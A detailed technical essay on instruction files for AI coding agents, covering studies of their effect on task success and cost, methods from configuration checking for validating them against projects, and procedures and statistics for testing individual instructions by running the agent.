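A developer may care less about single rules than about whether the file helps agents finish their tasks. Three studies from 2026 ran the same tasks with and without instruction files. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, used 138 tasks from 12 little-known projects whose developers had written such files. They also tested files that the agents had generated, on these tasks and on 300 others from well-known projects. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of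 AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex redo 124 small pull requests. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran fewer tasks but repeated each one three times. The table compares runs that had the developers' files with runs that had none:

| | Gloaguen and colleagues | Lulla and colleagues | Khatri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | Codex | Claude Code, Codex |
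| Tasks | 138 | 124 | 15 for Claude Code, 17 for Codex |
| Success | 2.4 points higher, not significant | Not measured | Claude Code: 25 of 45 runs, against 24 without; Codex: 29 of 51, against 30 |
| Time or cost | Cost about 19% higher | Median time 28.6% lower, median output tokens 16.6% lower | No clear change overall |

The studies did not detect any improvement in success rates. Khatri's experiment could have missed a large one, since its own simulations showed only a 57 percent chance of detecting a 30-point effect. Gloaguen and colleagues used far more tasks, but their 2.4-point difference could also be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would arise about one time in five if the files had no effect. Generated files did slightly worse than no file, though this difference was not significant either, and they raised the cost by 20 to 23 percent.

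The agents followed at least some of what the files said. When a file mentioned uv, a program for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. But overviews of the project did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. The tasks also came with detailed specifications, which left less for an instruction file to add. Khatri looked at runs that failed only a few tests and found that the agents had usually made programming mistakes. In one run, the agent knew which rule it had to enforce but connected the check wrongly, a mistake that more information about the project would not have prevented.

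An average can also hide a large effect on one agent. In Dhuri's experiment, the rules file lowered the four agents' average score by 7.7 points, mostly because Codex's score fell. But in 43 of the 56 pairs of runs, the scores were the same with and without the file.

The fifth prediction was that deleting half of a long instruction file would not measurably reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. Gloaguen and colleagues removed categories of content from generated files and saw no change in the results. If agents do about as well without any file, they should do about as well with half of one, unless the deleted half contains exceptions to rules in the other half. The prediction probably holds for benchmarks like theirs, though nobody has tested it by deleting the least relevant lines first.

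### Why the studies disagree about cost

Lulla and colleagues found savings, while Gloaguen and colleagues found extra costs. The choice of agent doesn't explain the difference, since both tested Codex with versions of GPT-5.2. In Gloaguen's tasks, a developer's file raised Codex's average cost from 38 to 54 cents, though with wide margins of error.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Lulla and colleagues report time and output tokens, but an agent reads far more text than it writes. The median total token count, including input, was 1.3 percent higher with the file, while the average was 9.9 percent lower because token use fell in a few very large runs. Gloaguen and colleagues report cost and the number of steps, not time.

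The two studies also used different tasks and files. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and kept only projects whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. They suspect that such a file saves the agent from exploring. This is plausible for small changes, but Gloaguen and colleagues found no such saving on their tasks.

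Khatri offers two other explanations, but neither is convincing. One is that Lulla and colleagues' savings result mechanically from longer prompts, but longer prompts would add input rather than reduce output. The other is that a file can affect success only on borderline tasks, which an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and that these tasks differ between agents. In Khatri's data, 6 of 15 tasks were borderline for exactly one of the two agents. This could make single-agent studies disagree about success, but Lulla and colleagues did not measure success, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested several agents.

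The content of the files probably matters more. Gloaguen's agents ran more tests and searched more files when they had instructions, which costs money. In Khatri's study, the file for opshin, a compiler, included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per session instead of 3.7, and its sessions were about 23 percent shorter. The result is tentative, because it comes from five tasks and Khatri found it only after looking at the data. Still, a line that requires more testing and one that warns against it should have opposite effects on cost. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating AGENTS.md as a single artifact, and studies each category of instruction separately.

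### Nobody checked whether the files were correct

None of the three studies first checked whether the instructions matched the projects. Gloaguen and colleagues used the files as the developers had committed them. Lulla and colleagues selected files by topic, and Khatri rated them for coverage and specificity. A file could score well on both of Khatri's criteria and still give precise instructions for a command that no longer exists.

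The average effect of such files combines the benefit of correct lines with the harm of wrong ones. Suppose a correct file raises success by 3 points and a faulty file lowers it by 12. If a fifth of the files are faulty, the average effect is zero (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12), and a study would wrongly suggest that instruction files make no difference. The real harm may be much smaller, since most wrong lines are irrelevant to a given task. But the agents that Mohammadi and colleagues tested made worse choices with a wrong coding standard than with none, so the harm can be large when a wrong line applies.

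Hidden tests check what a program does, so they seldom detect whether an agent followed a rule about indentation, comments or which library to use. An agent could ignore every such rule and still pass every test. In McMillan's experiment, adherence had no detectable relation to the share of tests passed once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks.

Such experiments would be more informative if researchers ran each task a third time, with a version of the file that someone had checked against the project and corrected. Researchers could also record whether the agent followed each applicable rule, as well as whether its work passed the tests. That would show whether a file failed to help because its instructions were wrong, the agent ignored them, or the task didn't depend on them.

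## Checking the text before an agent reads it

Correcting a wrong instruction before a session starts takes less work than repairing what an agent did because of it. Engineers have built many checkers for ordinary configuration, and all of them need something to compare a setting with, such as the source code of the program that uses it, the settings on other people's machines, or a language model's general knowledge of software.

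### Rules taken from source code

*Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) introduced SPEX, a tool that follows each setting through a program's source code to work out its valid values. For example, MySQL passes the value of `ft_stopword_file` to a function that opens files, so the value must be a file path. OpenLDAP changes any `index_intlen` below 4 to 4 and any above 255 to 255, so the valid range is 4 to 255. SPEX also finds links between settings. PostgreSQL uses `commit_siblings` only when `fsync` is on, and MySQL needs `ft_max_word_len` to be larger than `ft_min_word_len`. Developers have to tell SPEX where the program stores its settings, which took 2 to 29 lines for each of the seven systems in the study.

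SPEX inferred 3,800 constraints for more than 2,500 settings. The researchers checked them all by hand, and over 90 percent were correct in most categories. They then deliberately violated the constraints and ran each program's own tests. This exposed 743 weaknesses, where the program crashed, failed or carried on without identifying the wrong setting. In 599 of them, the program silently changed or ignored the value. For instance, OpenLDAP changed an `index_intlen` of 300 to 255, a limit missing from its manual. Developers confirmed or fixed 364 of the weaknesses.

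The team also examined 392 configuration errors that real users had made in four of the systems. SPEX could have helped avoid 24 to 38 percent of them, depending on the system. In another 18 to 38 percent, the setting met every constraint but did not do what the user wanted. Source code can't reveal these legal-but-wrong settings, because it contains no record of what the user intended.

### Comparison with other machines

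A setting that differs from everyone else's may be a mistake. *Automatic Misconfiguration Troubleshooting with PeerPressure* (Wang, Platt and colleagues, 2004) used this idea to diagnose faulty Windows computers. Windows keeps settings for many programs in a shared database, the Registry, which had about 200,000 entries on an average machine. The user runs the failing program while a tool records which entries the program reads. PeerPressure then looks up the same entries on other machines and estimates how likely each one is to be the cause.

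Suppose the program reads *t* entries. For one of them, *N* is the number of other machines, *m* is how many of those have the same value as the faulty machine, and *c* is the number of different values among them plus one for any value not yet seen. The estimated probability that this entry is the cause is:

P = (*N* + *c*) / (*N* + *ct* + *cm*(*t* − 1))

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea by comparing three entries on a faulty machine with those on five other machines. The first entry, which gives the type of `.htc` files, is missing on the faulty machine and identical on the other five. With *m* at 0 and *c* at 2, the formula gives 7/11, or 64 percent. The second records a visited website and is different on every machine, so *c* is 6 and the result is 11/23, or 48 percent. The third has the same value everywhere and gets 23 percent. (The formula treats each entry separately, so the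 percentages don't add up to 100.) With 87 other machines and the same pattern, the missing entry would rise to 96 percent and the website entry would stay at about 50, because a difference is suspicious mainly when all the other machines agree.

When tested with data from 87 computers, PeerPressure pinpointed the cause of 12 out of 20 real problems. For the other eight, it reduced the number of possible causes about a thousandfold.

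Zhang, Renganarayana and colleagues (2014), in *EnCore*, added information about the machine itself and about how settings relate to one another. This helps when the right value differs between machines, as with a path to a folder that exists on only some of them. *Software Configuration Learning and Recommendation*, a longer account of the work, reports 37 previously unknown misconfigurations in 25 public server images on Amazon's cloud and 24 in 22 images from a company's private cloud. (An image is a ready-made copy of a server that customers can start up.)

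### Language models as checkers

Source-code analysis has to be set up for each program, and comparison needs data from many machines. A language model needs neither, because it was trained on manuals, forum answers and other people's configuration files. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models*, tested this with a framework called Ciri. Ciri gives the model the file to check, a few examples of valid and invalid settings, and snippets of the code that uses the settings. It runs the same query several times and keeps the most common answer.

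The researchers tested eight models on ten widely used programs, using test files that were either valid or contained one planted error. In identifying the wrong setting, the models had an average precision of 0.40 to 0.60 and found 55 to 83 percent of the errors. Without the examples, GPT-4-Turbo's precision fell from 0.44 to 0.23.

Ciri with Claude 3 Opus found 45 of 51 real misconfigurations, missed 5 and gave one wrong answer. It took under a minute per file, while a method that ran the programs' own tests found 41 and took between 20 minutes and almost four hours. All 51 cases contained an error, so the results show little about false alarms on valid files.

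Ciri was good at spotting badly formed or out-of-range values, with an F1 score of about 0.8, but scored about 0.3 on settings that depended on one another or on the program's version. For example, the models missed an error in a file for the database HBase, which set how often to renew security keys while the security feature that uses them was off. The models also found more errors in well-known settings than in obscure ones, but raised more false alarms about the well-known ones. A wrong description can mislead the checker as well as the user. In an early trial, GPT-3.5 rejected a correct value of 0.01 because the setting's description suggested a percentage, when the program expected a fraction.

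All these models are at least two generations old, and current ones would surely score higher. But some of the difficulty comes from missing information, since no model can tell whether a file exists on a machine it can't access.

### What carries over to instruction files

A language model has no source code that determines which sentences are valid, so SPEX's method can't be applied to it directly. But the harness has fixed rules, such as how large a file it will load and how many levels of imports it follows, and a checker can apply those exactly. A checker can also compare statements about the project with the project itself, by looking for a path among the files, a command in the Makefile, or a version in the list of dependencies. It can test a rule about imports in the code too, once someone has translated the rule into a precise form.

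Such a lookup would have caught the outdated React version in Supabase's skill file, which a search for missing names, like DOCER's, could not.

Comparison with other projects is less useful. Many teams write an instruction because their project is unusual. Even if 95 percent of similar projects let agents edit any file, the orders service's rule about `migrations/` is still correct. Most instructions resemble the Registry's record of a visited website, where a difference means little. Wang and colleagues also had to write special rules so that PeerPressure would treat `1` and `"#1"` as the same value, and two sentences with the same meaning can differ far more than that. Comparison could work within one company, though. If 39 of its services tell agents to run `make test-all` and one says `make test`, somebody should look at the exception.

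Vague advice such as "write secure code" cannot be checked against a project, because nothing in the project could show that it is false. A language model can flag the wording as vague, but only the team can say what they meant.

Language models may be most useful for turning sentences into checks that an ordinary program can run. Lian and colleagues suggest having the model write a short script that tests, for example, whether a file exists and can be opened on the machine in question. For an instruction file, the model would work out what would make a line false, and the script would test for it. A developer could review the script once and run it after every change.

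### Thirty-one checks on 138,000 skill files

Checkers for agents' files already exist, but many look only at the text. In the largest study of this kind, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 public skill files from 20,556 repositories and ran 31 automatic checks on each. They took 14 of the checks from the official specification and vendor documentation for skills, and based the other 17 on research into security and software quality. The checks fall into seven categories:

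| Category | Checks | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Description used to select the skill | 6 | No indication of when to use it |
| Main text | 5 | Too long |
| Supporting files | 3 | Too much code in the main text |
| Material that doesn't belong | 4 | A changelog |
| Safety | 6 | A password in the text |
| Portability | 4 | The name of one particular model |
| Role and scope | 3 | "You are a..." |

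The checks flagged 91.8 percent of the files and found an average of 2.5 defects per file. The most common defect, in 52.3 percent of files, was a description that didn't say when to use the skill. This could matter because the harness initially shows the model only short descriptions, and the model uses them to choose a skill. But the next most common defect, in 44.3 percent of files, was a heading that repeated the skill's name, which wastes a few words and probably does no other harm.

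Zhang and colleagues tested each of 31 checks on one invented file with the defect and one without it. All passed, but this test can't show how many warnings about real files are correct. When they changed thresholds such as the maximum length, the overall figure stayed between 88.8 and 94.6 percent. The result is therefore stable, but it could still be wrong if the checks make consistent errors.

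To test whether poor descriptions matter, the researchers built a keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills. When the query came from information in the repository, the search ranked the right skill first for 88.5 percent of skills with sound descriptions and 82.6 percent of those with defective ones. When the query used only the skill's name and path, the figures were 26.7 and 24.3 percent. In real agents, a language model picks the skill and may pick the right one even if its description lacks the right keyword, so the difference could be smaller in practice.

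None of the 31 checks compares a skill with the project where someone uses it. A skill could pass them all and still contain an instruction to run a command that the team deleted last year. Smell detectors like the one dos Santos and colleagues built have the same limitation.

### Rare errors and false alarms

As with conflicts between pairs of instructions, even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a company's instruction files contain 1,000 claims, of which 2 percent are wrong, and a checker catches 90 percent of the wrong claims and falsely flags 5 percent of the correct ones. It will find 18 of the 20 errors but also flag 49 of the 980 correct claims. Only 27 percent of its 67 warnings will be right, and developers who find that the first few are false may ignore the rest.

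In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of correct claims that it falsely flags, its precision is:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

To reach 80 percent precision in this example, the checker could falsely flag no more than about one correct claim in 200.

Exact lookups can come close to that. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 claims name a path, a command or a version, and 8 of them are wrong. If a lookup finds all 8 and falsely flags 2 others, 80 percent of its warnings are correct. It catches fewer errors than the broader checker and misses the 12 among the 600 claims it doesn't examine, but a developer has 10 warnings to read instead of 67.

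Lookups are this precise only if the program checks the right strings. Only 42 percent of the missing paths that Ghimire and Damian reviewed were real errors. If developers marked real paths consistently, only 13 false alarms would remain in that sample, all for files that the build generates or version control ignores, and precision would rise to 85 percent (76 of 89).

The same checker has higher precision where errors are more common. Ghimire and Damian found that the code already broke about 18 percent of dependency rules when developers wrote them. Among 1,000 such rules, a checker that catches 90 percent of errors and falsely flags 5 percent of the rest would give 162 correct warnings and 41 false ones, a precision of 80 percent.

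When Ciri used Claude 3 Opus to decide whether a whole file contained an error, it caught 91 percent of the faulty files, and 65 percent of the files it flagged were faulty. Half of the test files were faulty, so by a rough calculation it must also have flagged about half of the valid ones. If only 2 percent of files were faulty, fewer than 4 percent of its warnings would be correct.

False alarms also arise when the checker can't see all the relevant files. *$\lambda_A$* (2026) ran a checker on 835 agent configurations from GitHub, most of which were settings files for agent-building frameworks. The researchers inspected 50 of the reported errors and judged 54 percent genuine. Nearly half of the configurations were split between a settings file and Python code, so a value that seemed missing could be in the code.

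### An audit in nine rounds

Some errors appear only when a checker compares several files. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, describes an audit of the instructions for seven agents that process a company's backlog of software tasks. Each agent had its own file, and an eighth file contained the rules they shared, for a total of 7,152 lines. Claude, which had also written the instructions, checked them for outdated versions, mismatched data formats, contradictions and four other kinds of problem. Calboreanu had the defects fixed after each round and then started another:

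| Round | Files read together | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |

The audit found 51 defects over about five weeks, or roughly 7 per 1,000 lines. Twelve were outdated references to Jira, the task tracker. The most serious defect was probably in round 8, where one agent wrote a task's priority in a field called `priority_score` while the next agent expected `fix_priority`. The second agent might have found no priorities to sort by and reported no error. Each file looked correct by itself, and Claude found all five mismatches of this kind only after it began reading files together.

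Other audits may need fewer than nine rounds. Claude read more files at once in later rounds, so a single careful pass over all eight files might have found most of the defects at the start, but Calboreanu did not try this. Some repairs also caused new problems. Removing a setting in round 5 made an entry in the change history wrong, and the audit found this error in round 6. Searches for particular words confirmed that repairs had been made but missed passages whose meaning was out of date.

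Calboreanu stopped after one round without findings but recommends waiting for two. A second round can catch what the first missed. In a separate test, models from four companies each checked a 114-line specification with five planted defects three times. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Grok 4.3 missed an outdated reference in every run, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed a mismatch between two files in one run of three. If a model misses a defect one time in three and each attempt is independent, the defect has a 1/3 chance of surviving one check and a 1/9 chance of surviving two. Because Grok missed the outdated reference every time, catching it would take a different model rather than another round with Grok.

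Calboreanu was the only person to classify the defects, and compared the labels for 18 of them with those of a panel of four language models. The two sets of labels agreed on the type of defect in 83 percent of cases and on its severity in 72 percent. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.80 for type and 0.46 for severity. The gap between type and severity is wider for kappa because severity had only three levels and most defects were medium, so two raters would often agree by chance. With so few cases, the true kappa for severity could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. The study did not measure whether the repairs improved the agents' work.

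### Noticing when the code has changed

Repeating a full audit after every commit would take a lot of work. Watching for changes to the code that an instruction describes takes less. Vasilopoulos (2026, *Codified Context*) did this while building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code. The agents' instructions and reference documents had grown to about 26,000 lines in 54 files.

At least twice, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a document about combat still described character statistics as stored values, although the program now computed them, and the agent connected the damage calculation to the old values. Vasilopoulos gives no details of the other case, but caught both errors in the same session. The code had looked correct, and the problems appeared only in testing.

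Vasilopoulos therefore wrote a detector that runs at the start of each session. It checks recent commits against a list of which source files belong to which part of the program. If someone has changed a part's source files without updating the document about it, the detector adds a warning to the agent's context. The document may still be correct, since the change may have been trivial. The detector can also miss an error if someone edits the document but leaves the outdated sentence in place. Vasilopoulos did not measure how often either happens, and suggests comparing the meaning of the document with the changed code as a next step.

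A stored hash can make this more precise. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different hash. Git already computes one for every file and folder. When a developer has checked a line, they can record the hash of what it describes:

```
- `src/db/` holds the code that reads and writes the database.
<!-- checked against src/db at 4be19c7 -->
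```

A program can later compare this hash with the current one and list the lines that need another look. Unlike a search of recent commits, the comparison still works if nobody runs it for a year. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies a similar principle to tests of agents' work, where each verdict belongs to a particular version of the work and of the test. Claude Code removes the comments containing these hashes at launch.

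A changed hash shows only that something is different. If a developer corrects a comment in `src/db/`, the hash changes but the line is still true. If someone puts a database query in `src/api/`, the line becomes misleading but the hash of `src/db/` stays the same. The hash therefore has to cover everything that could make the line false, but covering more causes more false alarms. A line that only gives a folder's location needs no hash, because a direct lookup can check it.

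### A checking order for the orders service

The most sensible order is to start with checks that are cheap and rarely wrong, and leave those that need a person's judgement for later. For the orders service it could look like this:

| Step | Line | What to compare it with | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three lines about `src/api/`, `src/db/` and `migrations/` | The project's folders | Program |
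| 2 | Build with `make build`; run the tests with `make test` | The commands in the Makefile | Program |
| 3 | Run the tests with `make test` | The test command that the build server uses | Developer, if they differ |
| 4 | Use 4-space indentation | The formatter's settings and the existing files | Developer, if they differ |
| 5 | The contents of the three folders | Imports of the database library, and the scripts themselves | Model suggests, developer confirms |
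| 6 | Never edit a script in `migrations/` once it is on the main branch | Past edits to those scripts | Developer |
| 7 | Run the tests before every commit | Nothing in the project | Developer |
| 8 | The whole file | A fresh copy of the project on a clean machine | Program, then developer |

Steps 1 and 2 take seconds, so they can run at every commit. Ghimire and Damian also recommend running such checks whenever the instruction file changes. Step 2 should look for the command in the Makefile instead of just running it, because if the project has a folder called `build` but no command of that name, `make build` reports nothing to do and finishes without an error.

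In step 3, the developer could find that `make test` runs only the quick tests while the build server uses `make test-all`. In step 4, they may find that the older files in `src/db/` use two spaces. The developer can then record those files as an exception in both the instruction and the checker. Ghimire and Damian stress that checkers need to allow for exceptions and unfinished migrations. Otherwise the same warnings would return at every commit.

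In step 5, a program can list files outside `src/db/` that import the database library, and a model can judge whether they contain queries. If step 6 reveals several edits to old migration scripts, the team should probably add the reason for the rule. For step 7, a developer has to decide whether "every commit" includes one that changes only a comment. This is also a good time to check each pair of the seven instructions for conflicts.

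Steps 3 to 7 don't need to run every day. Some can run when the hash changes, and a regular review can cover the rest. Vasilopoulos reviewed all 54 files every two weeks, which took 30 to 45 minutes, and spent one to two hours a week on maintenance in total. Reviewing eight lines would take a few minutes.

Step 8 checks for missing instructions. A program copies the project to a clean machine and runs only the commands in the instruction file. If the tests need a database and the file has no command to start one, `make test` will fail there, even though it works on the developers' own machines, where one is always running. The developers can then add the missing command.

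## Testing a change of instructions by running the agent

A setting can pass every check on its value and still make a system misbehave. In one case, a user of the HBase database raised `hbase.ipc.server.callqueue.handler.factor` from 0.1 to 2. That version of HBase had no code to reject the number, but values above 1 create too many request handlers and slow the database down. In Hadoop, turning on `hadoop.security.authorization` was valid, but it made the program run code with an undiscovered bug. A checker without the limit of 1 would accept the HBase value, and no checker of values could have found the Hadoop bug, because the value was right.

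Both examples come from *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which proposes running the program with the new settings before deploying them. The same approach applies to an instruction file. A developer can confirm that `make test` exists, but has to run the agent to see whether it uses the command before a commit.

### Existing tests with new settings

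Mature programs already have thousands of tests, which normally run with default settings. Sun and colleagues changed the functions through which a program reads its configuration, so that a test receives the values an operator is about to deploy. Some tests work only with one particular value, so the researchers had to find out which settings each test could check:

1. Run all the tests and record which settings each one reads.
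2. For each test, drop any setting that the test itself fixes.
3. Try up to three other valid values for each remaining setting. If the test fails on a valid value, it depends on a different one, so drop that setting too.

This gave them 7,974 tests covering 392 settings in five systems. They then reproduced 64 failures that users had reported, 51 caused by wrong settings and 13 by bugs that valid settings exposed. The generated tests caught 51 of the 64 failures, and 62 after the researchers edited 11 tests by hand, mostly to remove a fixed value. PCheck, the tool that tries out settings at startup, would have caught 41 by an optimistic estimate.

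The tests did less well on 1,055 errors that the researchers planted, missing 300 of them (28.4 percent). In 184 of these cases no test triggered the effect of the error, and in 42 a test triggered it but didn't check for it. The other 74 had no visible effect, because the program corrected or hid the mistake. A test of an agent can likewise miss a bad instruction if no task calls for the instruction or nobody scores the behaviour it affects.

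Sun and colleagues also tested 92 configuration files from public server images. They report no false alarms, but they don't count 76 of the 85 rejected values, which were correct on the servers they came from. Those 76 failed because the test machine lacked a file or network address, or because the tests belonged to a newer version of the program. A trial of an instruction file can mislead in the same way if it uses a different model, harness or copy of the project from the one the team uses.

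Configuration fuzzing automatically generates many unusual combinations of settings that nobody plans to deploy, sometimes discards the unpromising ones with quick tests, and runs the whole system on the rest. This works well for finding crashes, but a wrong instruction seldom causes one. For an agent, varying the task is probably more useful. Jarmak cites work by Sclar and colleagues on 53 mostly simple tasks, in which changing only the format of a prompt shifted accuracy by a median of 7.5 percentage points. A rule that works for one phrasing of a request may therefore fail for another.

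### Releasing a change in stages

Some problems appear only in real use, so large operators also test a new configuration on a small part of the live system. Tang and colleagues (2015), in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, describe four safeguards at a company whose engineers changed its configuration thousands of times a day:

1. A program checks the new values against rules that engineers have written for them.
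2. A colleague reviews the change as if it were code.
3. If the change affects the products that users see, automatic tests run in an isolated environment.
4. The change goes to a small group of live servers, for example 20, and then to a cluster of several thousand. At each stage, a program compares their health with that of servers on the old configuration, and the change fails if, say, users click on noticeably fewer links.

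The trial takes about ten minutes. The change then reaches hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds, along with any error the trial missed. Engineers release new features more gradually, starting with a small share of employees, and can switch them off immediately if something goes wrong. Even with these safeguards, configuration changes caused 16 percent of the company's service-level incidents, according to figures that Sun and colleagues take from the same work. The company, now called Meta, still uses trial groups and gradual release, according to its *trust but canary configuration safety at scale* (2026).

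More trials also mean more false alarms. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account by a Meta engineer, describes a hypothetical change that has to pass three trials, each of which occasionally fails a safe change. A safe change passes all three 86 percent of the time, but only 23 percent of the time after three more trials are added, one of them very unreliable. Meta finds the unreliable trials by running them on changes to a setting that no program reads. These changes can't do any harm, so every failure is a false alarm.

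A company that installs an instruction file on 2,000 developers' machines could copy this procedure by giving the new version to 100 randomly chosen developers for a week and comparing how often their pull requests and those of the other developers fail the automatic checks. The trial would take longer than one on servers, because a server handles thousands of requests in ten minutes and a developer may start only a dozen sessions a day. Restoring the old file would not remove code that agents had already written under the new one. A team of five is too small for a useful trial group, so it has to do most of its testing before release.

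### A test for one instruction

Before anyone can test an instruction, it has to be clear what would count as breaking it. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding under constraints, rejects "Write clean code" for this reason and accepts a rule that every new helper method must have a comment explaining its purpose. The rule "Never edit a script in `migrations/` once it is on the main branch" also qualifies. A team could test it as follows:

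1. Write tasks that tempt the agent to break the rule. For example, an old script on the main branch limits phone numbers to 10 characters, and the task is to allow 20. The agent can edit the old script, which breaks the rule, or add a new one, which doesn't.
2. Add tasks where the rule should make no difference, such as correcting a script that is not yet on the main branch. If the agent refuses to touch that script, it is applying the rule too broadly.
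3. Run every task with and without the line and leave the rest of the file as it is. Start each run from a fresh copy of the project with no notes from earlier sessions, and mix the order of the two versions so that a change in the vendor's service affects both.
4. Score each run by program where possible. Here the program only has to check whether a script from the main branch has changed. Also run the project's tests, in case the line has side effects.
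5. Repeat the test when the model or the harness changes, or when a stored hash shows that the code behind the instruction has changed.

Huang and colleagues score rules as pass, fail or not applicable. The third option is necessary because an agent that gives up before it reaches the database has neither followed nor broken a rule about migrations. *TellOnce* (2026) reports that its automatic checks could not reliably judge 19 of 31 rules from the recorded event they used. A person or a second model has to score such rules, and the team should then compare some of those verdicts with its own.

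The combination of results matters more than the score with the line alone:

| Without the line | With the line | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent usually breaks the rule | Agent usually follows it | The line works |
| Agent usually follows the rule | Agent usually follows it | This model doesn't need the line for these tasks |
| Agent usually breaks the rule | Agent usually breaks it | The line did not load, is unclear, or loses to another instruction |
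| Agent usually follows the rule | Agent usually breaks it | The agent misreads the line |

Zhu and colleagues tested their written rules by running the agent in randomised blocks, each of which included every version of the guidance. Of the 240 runs, 238 produced working code, so the guidance rarely, if ever, stopped the agent from producing code that worked.

Vendors' own tests can't replace running the agent after a change of instructions. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined more than 300 public tests of one coding agent and found that none ran the agent on representative programming tasks. Harness changes that made the agent worse therefore passed all of them.

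### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent breaks the migrations rule in 10 percent of the runs that call for it. The chance that a single run goes well is 0.9, and the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is 0.9 to the power of *n*. This is 5.2 percent for 28 runs and 4.7 percent for 29, so a team needs 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure rate *p*, the number is

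*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

If an agent breaks a rule in 10 percent of runs, a team needs 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. It needs 59 runs if the failure rate is 5 percent, and 299 if it is 1 percent. After 29 runs without a failure, the team can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 10 percent, but not that it is low, because a rule with a 5 percent failure rate would show no failures in 29 runs 23 percent of the time.

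The runs should also cover different kinds of task. The 10 percent failure rate could be an average over ten kinds, with the rule always failing on one and never on the others. A team that picked one kind at random and ran it 29 times would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures.

Comparing two wordings takes many more runs. Suppose the old wording fails in 10 percent of runs and the new one in 5 percent. In 29 runs of each, the team would expect about three failures with the old wording and one or two with the new. Almost a third of the time, the better wording would fail at least as often as the worse one. To detect a difference between failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each wording needs roughly

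*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. The 7.85 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it requires about four times as many runs:

| Failure rate with the old wording | With the new wording | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 432 |
| 10% | 2% | 135 |
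| 30% | 10% | 59 |
| 90% | 10% | 7 |

The last row uses an exact test because the formula is too rough there. A line that completely changes the agent's behaviour, like the sentence Xu and Wu tested, shows its effect in a handful of runs. Most wording edits are more like the first row, which needs 864 runs, and few teams will make that many to choose between two sentences.

Jarmak recommends choosing in advance the smallest difference that would change the decision, and running both versions of the instructions on the same tasks. Comparing results task by task removes much of the variation between easy and hard tasks, so fewer runs are needed. This comparison works only if both versions start from the same state of the project.

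A team can also use Meta's harmless setting and compare two groups of runs with identical instruction files. Any difference between the groups is noise, and a new wording has to improve results by clearly more than that. The noise can be considerable. Jarmak cites Bjarnason and colleagues, who found in 60,000 recorded attempts at a standard benchmark that the success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs of the benchmark.

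### Removing one rule at a time

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this type, with more than 5,000 runs of Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems in Python projects, with tests that check whether each one is solved. The researchers first ran the agent three times on every problem and kept the 58 that it solved once or twice, because a rule can hardly affect a task that the agent always or never solves.

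For 35 of these tasks, Zhang and colleagues wrote a file of 18 general rules and removed one at a time. With the full file, the agent solved 65.7 percent of the tasks. Removing "Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features" lowered that rate by 20 points, or seven tasks. Removing the prohibition on new dependencies lowered it by 8.6 points, and removing the one on changes to unrelated files lowered it by 5.7. Removing any of four positive instructions, including "follow the existing code style", raised it by more than 5 points. Removing any of the other 11 rules made little difference. They conclude that developers should tell agents what not to do rather than what to do.

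The advice is plausible for small repairs, where unnecessary changes are likely to break something, but the evidence for it is weak. Each task is worth 2.9 points, so the benefit of the rule about unrelated files amounts to two tasks. Only the result for refactoring was statistically significant on its own, and with 18 comparisons there is about a 60 percent chance of at least one such result even if no rule has any effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the refactoring result would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. They rely on the pattern that all three helpful rules were prohibitions and all four harmful ones were not, but this pattern disappears if only changes of at least 10 points are counted.

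In another test, they tried each of the 18 rules alone on 17 tasks that the agent usually solved. The rule against new dependencies, which had seemed helpful in the full file, was now among the three most harmful, with four failures. Most of the failures in this test could be due to chance. The agent failed two of the 17 tasks when it tried them again without any rules, and at that rate about 11 of the rules would appear to break two or more tasks, compared with the 14 that did.

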